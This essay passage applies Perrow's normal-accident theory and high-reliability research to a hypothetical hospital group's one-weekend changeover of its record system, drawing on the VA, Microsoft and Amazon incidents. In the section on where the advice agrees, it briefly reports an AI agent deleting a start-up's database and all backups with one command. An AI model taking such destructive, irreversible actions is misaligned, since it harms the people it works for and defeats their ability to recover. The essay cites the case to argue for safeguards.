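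Some companies are responding by letting AI do the reviewing. In September 2026 GitHub, where many companies keep their code, let its AI assistant Copilot approve pull requests as well as comment on them, as Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*. In November Anthropic launched a set of reviewing agents, which Smith (2026) describes in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*. AI review removes the queue, but if the same model writes a change and approves it, the approval may add little.

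Amazon reportedly moved in the opposite direction. In March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site and app had failed for nearly six hours, the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. It cited a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's shops. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that an early version of an internal document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted that reference before the meeting.

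Amazon says the report of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools is false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Rogelberg (2026) reports the same denial in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

Amazon does seem to have tightened some controls. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* quotes Treadwell announcing temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 of the most important retail systems. Both accounts could be largely true if those practices applied to all changes, not specifically to AI-assisted ones.

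Senior sign-off would have prevented the wiki incident only if the senior engineer had known that the page was out of date. Someone who checked the advice against the same wiki would have approved it. Amazon says its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. Limiting that spread would help even if nobody spotted the error, and the hospital board could limit the spread of errors by moving fewer hospitals at once.

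### Perrow's advice: abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve

Perrow based his policy advice on a second chart. One axis is a system's potential for catastrophe, from system accidents and component failure accidents together, and the other is the cost of the alternatives. Piccard's *Book Review Normal Accidents* (2011) describes three regions in the chart.

| Advice | When it applies | Perrow's examples |
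|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential for catastrophe and cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Less potential for catastrophe, or costlier alternatives, or large benefits | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential for catastrophe, or very costly alternatives | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road safety |

Leveson and her co-authors object that complexity and coupling concern only how likely an accident is, not how much harm it would do. The policy chart partly addresses this objection because it also takes harm into account. It also shows that Perrow did not want to abandon every complex, tightly coupled system, since he would tolerate and improve chemical plants.

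Perrow defines a catastrophe as hundreds of deaths at once, or thousands of lives shortened or crippled. A few hours of bad dose checks would probably do less harm than that, but an error that nobody noticed for months might do as much or more. The potential for catastrophe is therefore moderate, and depends on how quickly staff would notice the error.

The cost of the alternatives depends on what the board compares. If the choice is between the new system and keeping an ageing one indefinitely, the alternative is expensive, and Perrow would advise tolerating the new system and improving it. If the choice is between one weekend and several months, the alternative costs little more than some licence fees and extra staff time. In that case the board should abandon the weekend version, or at least restrict it to a few hospitals. Perrow drew the chart for whole technologies, so applying it to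 a single plan goes beyond its original purpose. But using it prompts the board to look for a cheaper way to get most of the same benefit, which reviewing the 40 steps would not do.

The board should also ask who bears the risk. Piccard reports Perrow's complaint that risk assessors add up risks and benefits without considering whose they are. The group would save the licence fee, while the patients would risk getting the wrong doses and have no say in the decision.

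Perrow's closing advice in *Normal Accidents* is to abandon some systems, redesign others "regardless of short-run costs" and regulate others, however imperfectly. He adds that better training alone will not solve the problem.

### The high-reliability advice: rehearse, allow a halt, report near misses

Researchers of high-reliability organizations would start with practice. Before the real weekend, staff could run all 40 steps on a copy of the system with made-up patients, once by day and once with the night shift. They should also rehearse going back to the old system from step 35, the last step that allows it. A rehearsal at one hospital would not reproduce the laboratory backlog, because a single hospital catches up in ten minutes, so the rehearsal has to put the load of all 12 hospitals on a copy of the link.

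These researchers would also let any nurse or pharmacist halt the change at their own hospital, as any sailor can halt operations on an aircraft carrier's flight deck. Under this plan, a halt is safe on Saturday and barely manageable on Sunday morning. After step 36, a halt would leave the hospital with no working computer system, so a sensible nurse would hesitate to call one. The board could fix this by delaying the shutdown by a month.

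People also need to feel able to use the authority. Dulac and colleagues point out that managers often call safety their first priority while pressing staff to meet a deadline. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver counting down to the launch that would effectively complete the space station. Fitting 40 steps into a weekend before a Monday morning deadline creates similar pressure.

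Staff who notice a wrong dose before a patient gets it would file near-miss reports. Somebody has to read all the reports together every few hours, because a wrong dose that looks like a slip at one hospital looks like a fault in the system when it turns up at five.

The VA had several of these things in place. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), its safety specialists had identified pharmacy problems by May 2021, after the first site in Spokane, Washington, had switched. For instance, changes to a patient's medication list might not show up at the next appointment. VA leaders had the power to stop the rollout and knew of continuing problems, but they still took the system to four more sites. One was Columbus, Ohio, which switched in April 2022. Over the next 11 months,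 problems the specialists had already identified played a part in 32 per cent of the pharmacy safety reports there.

Columbus had also prepared well. The chief of pharmacy started a year ahead and consulted the staff in Spokane. Prescriptions still piled up, and the hospital had to hire nine more clinical pharmacists, a 62 per cent increase. Its pharmacy leaders devised about 29 workarounds to keep medicines moving. High-reliability researchers would admire that resilience. The inspectors praised the staff's commitment but warned that workarounds can create new errors. The workarounds may also have made it easier for leaders to continue the rollout, because they kept the pharmacy running.

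### All 12 hospitals at once, or one first

Once the plan has passed one review, it has a 14.9 per cent chance of still containing a flaw. Suppose that flaw would make the changeover fail at every hospital. If all 12 hospitals switch together, the expected number of failures is 12 × 0.149 = 1.79. This is an average of two outcomes, an 85 per cent chance that no changeover fails and a 15 per cent chance that all 12 do.

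Now suppose one hospital goes first. If there is a flaw, there is an 80 per cent chance that it causes the first hospital to fail and the group stops. In the other 20 per cent of cases, the extra support staff unknowingly work around the flaw, and the other 11 hospitals fail later. The expected number of failures is 0.149 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11) = 0.45. If the first hospital also failed in those cases, and nobody understood why, the figure would be 0.48.

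| How the group launches | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| All 12 at once | 1.79 |
| One first, and the group always stops if it sees a flaw | 0.45 |
| One first, but the group ignores half of what it sees | 1.10 |
| One first, but half of all flaws appear only with all 12 running | 1.12 |

The third row describes the VA's problem. A trial at one site protects the others only if somebody is ready to stop the rollout, so the board should decide in advance which findings would stop it and who would make that decision.

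The last row covers flaws that a trial cannot reveal. If a flaw appears only when all 12 hospitals are running, the trial hospital runs without trouble, the group carries on, and the expected number of failures from that kind of flaw is still 1.79. The laboratory backlog is a milder problem because it comes from hospitals switching at the same time, so a group that never switched more than three at once would avoid it, though without discovering it. By contrast, an overload on the first busy Monday with all 12 hospitals on the new system would stay hidden until the last one had joined.

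Such a flaw can lie dormant for months. On 12 November 2026, a defect dormant since July took down Microsoft's email and other office services in 74 countries, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Microsoft (2026) explains that three conditions triggered it together: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the servers that handle email, and North American use was at its peak. Without the defect, the servers would have handled all three at once.

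As servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to the others and overloaded those too. Woodruff reports that about 14 per cent of capacity was out of service beforehand, more than 80 per cent of the servers stopped responding within two hours, and the outage lasted almost a day. Releasing changes in stages and rolling them back, the usual protections against a bad change, did not help because the change was months old.

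The hospital group could reduce this risk by sending artificial orders from the other 11 hospitals through the new system while only one uses it for real. It could also run the trial through at least one busy Monday and one planned maintenance period. But it cannot test every combination of conditions, as the three conditions in Microsoft's case show.

Staging can also fail as a safeguard. Microsoft normally releases changes in five phases over several days, starting with test systems that hold no customer data. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* describes an earlier outage in which a defect in the release system sent a change to every phase at once. The board could guard against this by having a person at each hospital start the changeover there, so that no single command could start all 12.

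Another problem in the VA's rollout existed only because some hospitals had switched to the new system and others had not. Both groups shared a database of patients' medicines, and the new system sent it the wrong identifying codes for drugs from the VA's mail-order pharmacy, which fills about 80 per cent of the VA's outpatient prescriptions. The software at hospitals still on the old system used those codes to check new prescriptions for dangerous combinations and allergies. Nobody noticed the fault for more than two years, until staff at one of those hospitals found it in March 2023.

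The tests had confirmed that data from the new system reached the database, but not that it was correct when the old system read it. A software fix a week later stopped new errors but did not correct the old records. More than six months after the discovery, the records of about 120,000 patients were still wrong. About 67,000 of these patients had received care and prescriptions at old-system hospitals, and the VA didn't know whether any had been harmed.

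If every hospital had switched on the same day, no doctor would have been left using the old checks, but every patient would have faced the new system's other problems at once. Staging is still better for the invented group, even though it creates interactions between the old and new systems. The board should ask the planner to list everything that passes between the two systems while both are running, and should have testers check each item at the receiving end.

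The VA later largely paused the project for years to fix errors, then resumed it in waves in 2026. Four medical centres in Ohio and Kentucky switched over in June, in the second wave of the year (Olsen, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*).

Fast changes sometimes work. The American health company Kaiser Permanente went from 12 copies of its record system to two in under three hours, according to *How Kaiser Permanente Cut 12 EHR Instances to 2 in Under Three Hours* (Cowles, 2026). Cowles, the company's chief information and technology officer, argues that the success of such projects depends on disciplined execution, culture and decision-making, which is close to the high-reliability view. But a plan with a 14.9 per cent chance of failure would also succeed most of the time, so a single success is weak evidence that the method is safe. Merging copies of a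 system may also be easier than introducing a new one.

### Where the advice agrees and where it conflicts

Both theories favour slack, which here means hiring extra pharmacists before the change, since Columbus turned out to need them, and having a data link with spare capacity. Both also favour a way back, which means keeping the old system up to date for a month after each hospital switches. The old system is little help if the same fault can destroy it too. Woodruff mentions an AI agent that, in April 2026, deleted a start-up's main database and all its backups with one command in nine seconds. The board should therefore make sure that neither the planner nor any agent carrying out its plan can delete the old system or its records.

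In Sagan's comparison, the two sides disagreed about whether extra checks make a system safer and how far to trust training. They would also disagree about when to refuse a plan. Perrow would refuse one that could do great harm if the alternatives were cheap. High-reliability researchers would rarely start by refusing, since they think good organization can make hazardous work reliable.

The board can draw on both when it considers extra checks. Suppose the planner offers a program that blocks every order with out-of-date laboratory results. That would stop the wrong doses in the invented flaw, but it would also stop most ordering at nine hospitals on Sunday morning and send all of them to the support team at once. A second pharmacist who checks high-risk doses by hand would be slower but would not create a new link between the hospitals. The pharmacist could also catch wrong doses from causes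 that nobody had listed, if the information on the screen was right.

Training is reliable for tasks that staff can practise until they do them well, such as running a ward on paper, but much less so for working out on a Sunday morning why doses at nine hospitals look wrong. If that happens, staff should go back to the old system before looking for the cause, which they can do if the board has postponed step 36.

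### The cost of refusing

Refusing the plan may not be safe, because the old system can also do harm. Dulac and his co-authors argue that if organizations had to resolve every uncertainty before using a system, most high-risk systems would shut down and society would lose important services. They note that NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force, each allowing the shuttle to fly with a potential problem that engineers had not fully resolved. The shuttle only partly supports their argument, because NASA lost two shuttles and their crews, but the argument holds for hospitals.

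Suppose the new system would prevent one serious drug error per hospital every two months. If one hospital switched first and the other 11 waited two months, 11 errors would occur that an immediate launch would have prevented. Waiting would also avoid 1.79 − 0.45 = 1.34 failed changeovers on average. It is therefore worth waiting if a failed changeover causes more than about eight serious errors, which seems likely in a hospital with hundreds of patients.

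Refusing the new system for a whole year is much harder to justify. Compared with starting at one hospital, it would leave about 61 more errors unprevented and avoid 0.45 failed changeovers. Refusal would be better only if each failure caused more than about 136 serious errors. This calculation leaves out the time needed to repair a flaw found at the first hospital, but including it would not change the result much. On these figures, the board should probably refuse the weekend plan and ask for a staged one. If the flaws mostly appeared only with all 12 hospitals running, staging would gain much less, and the case for refusal would be stronger.

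Neither theory supplies the figures for this comparison or the level of risk at which the board should reject a plan. Perrow used his own judgement to place the curves that divide the regions on his policy chart. Dulac and his co-authors do not offer a threshold either. They call the question of how much risk is acceptable "trans-scientific", the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that scientists can inform but not settle. An AI planner could estimate how many errors each option would cause, but the board would still have to decide how much risk to patients a faster launch is worth. It would do well to set that limit before it sees a plan, when nobody has yet promised the hospitals a date.

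### Lifeboats

Much of the board's difficulty comes from trying to predict what might go wrong. Dulac and his co-authors point out that this is not always necessary, because a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink. The harm and the remedy are the same whether the cause is a rock, a fire or a faulty valve. This is their best answer to Perrow's pessimism, because the approach reduces the damage even though nobody can foresee every interaction.

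For the hospitals, the equivalent of a sinking ship is doctors being unable to order medicines safely. The lifeboats would be a printed list of every patient's drugs and allergies, a supply of common medicines on each ward, and enough staff who can work on paper. The hospitals can prepare these without a theory about steps 14 and 22. They should print the lists from the old system before the copying starts, because lists from the new one could repeat its errors.

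The hospitals' fallback also needs enough staff. If the group has 60 people who can help wards run on paper, and each hospital needs 20, they can support three hospitals at once but not 12. This is another reason to move no more than three at a time, and it applies even if the board doesn't know which flaws the plan contains.

The comparison with a sinking ship holds only if people know that something is wrong. Hospital staff turn to paper charts when a system stops working, but they have no reason to do so if it keeps running and approves wrong doses. The VA's doctors relied on faulty checks for more than two years. The hospitals therefore need a way to detect errors that does not depend on knowing their cause. Each day, pharmacists could pick orders at random and check them by hand against the patient's notes and the laboratory's own records. If 2 per cent of orders were wrong, a sample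 of 150 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If only one order in a thousand was wrong, that chance would fall to 14 per cent, and the pharmacists would have to check about 3,000 orders to bring it back to 95 per cent.
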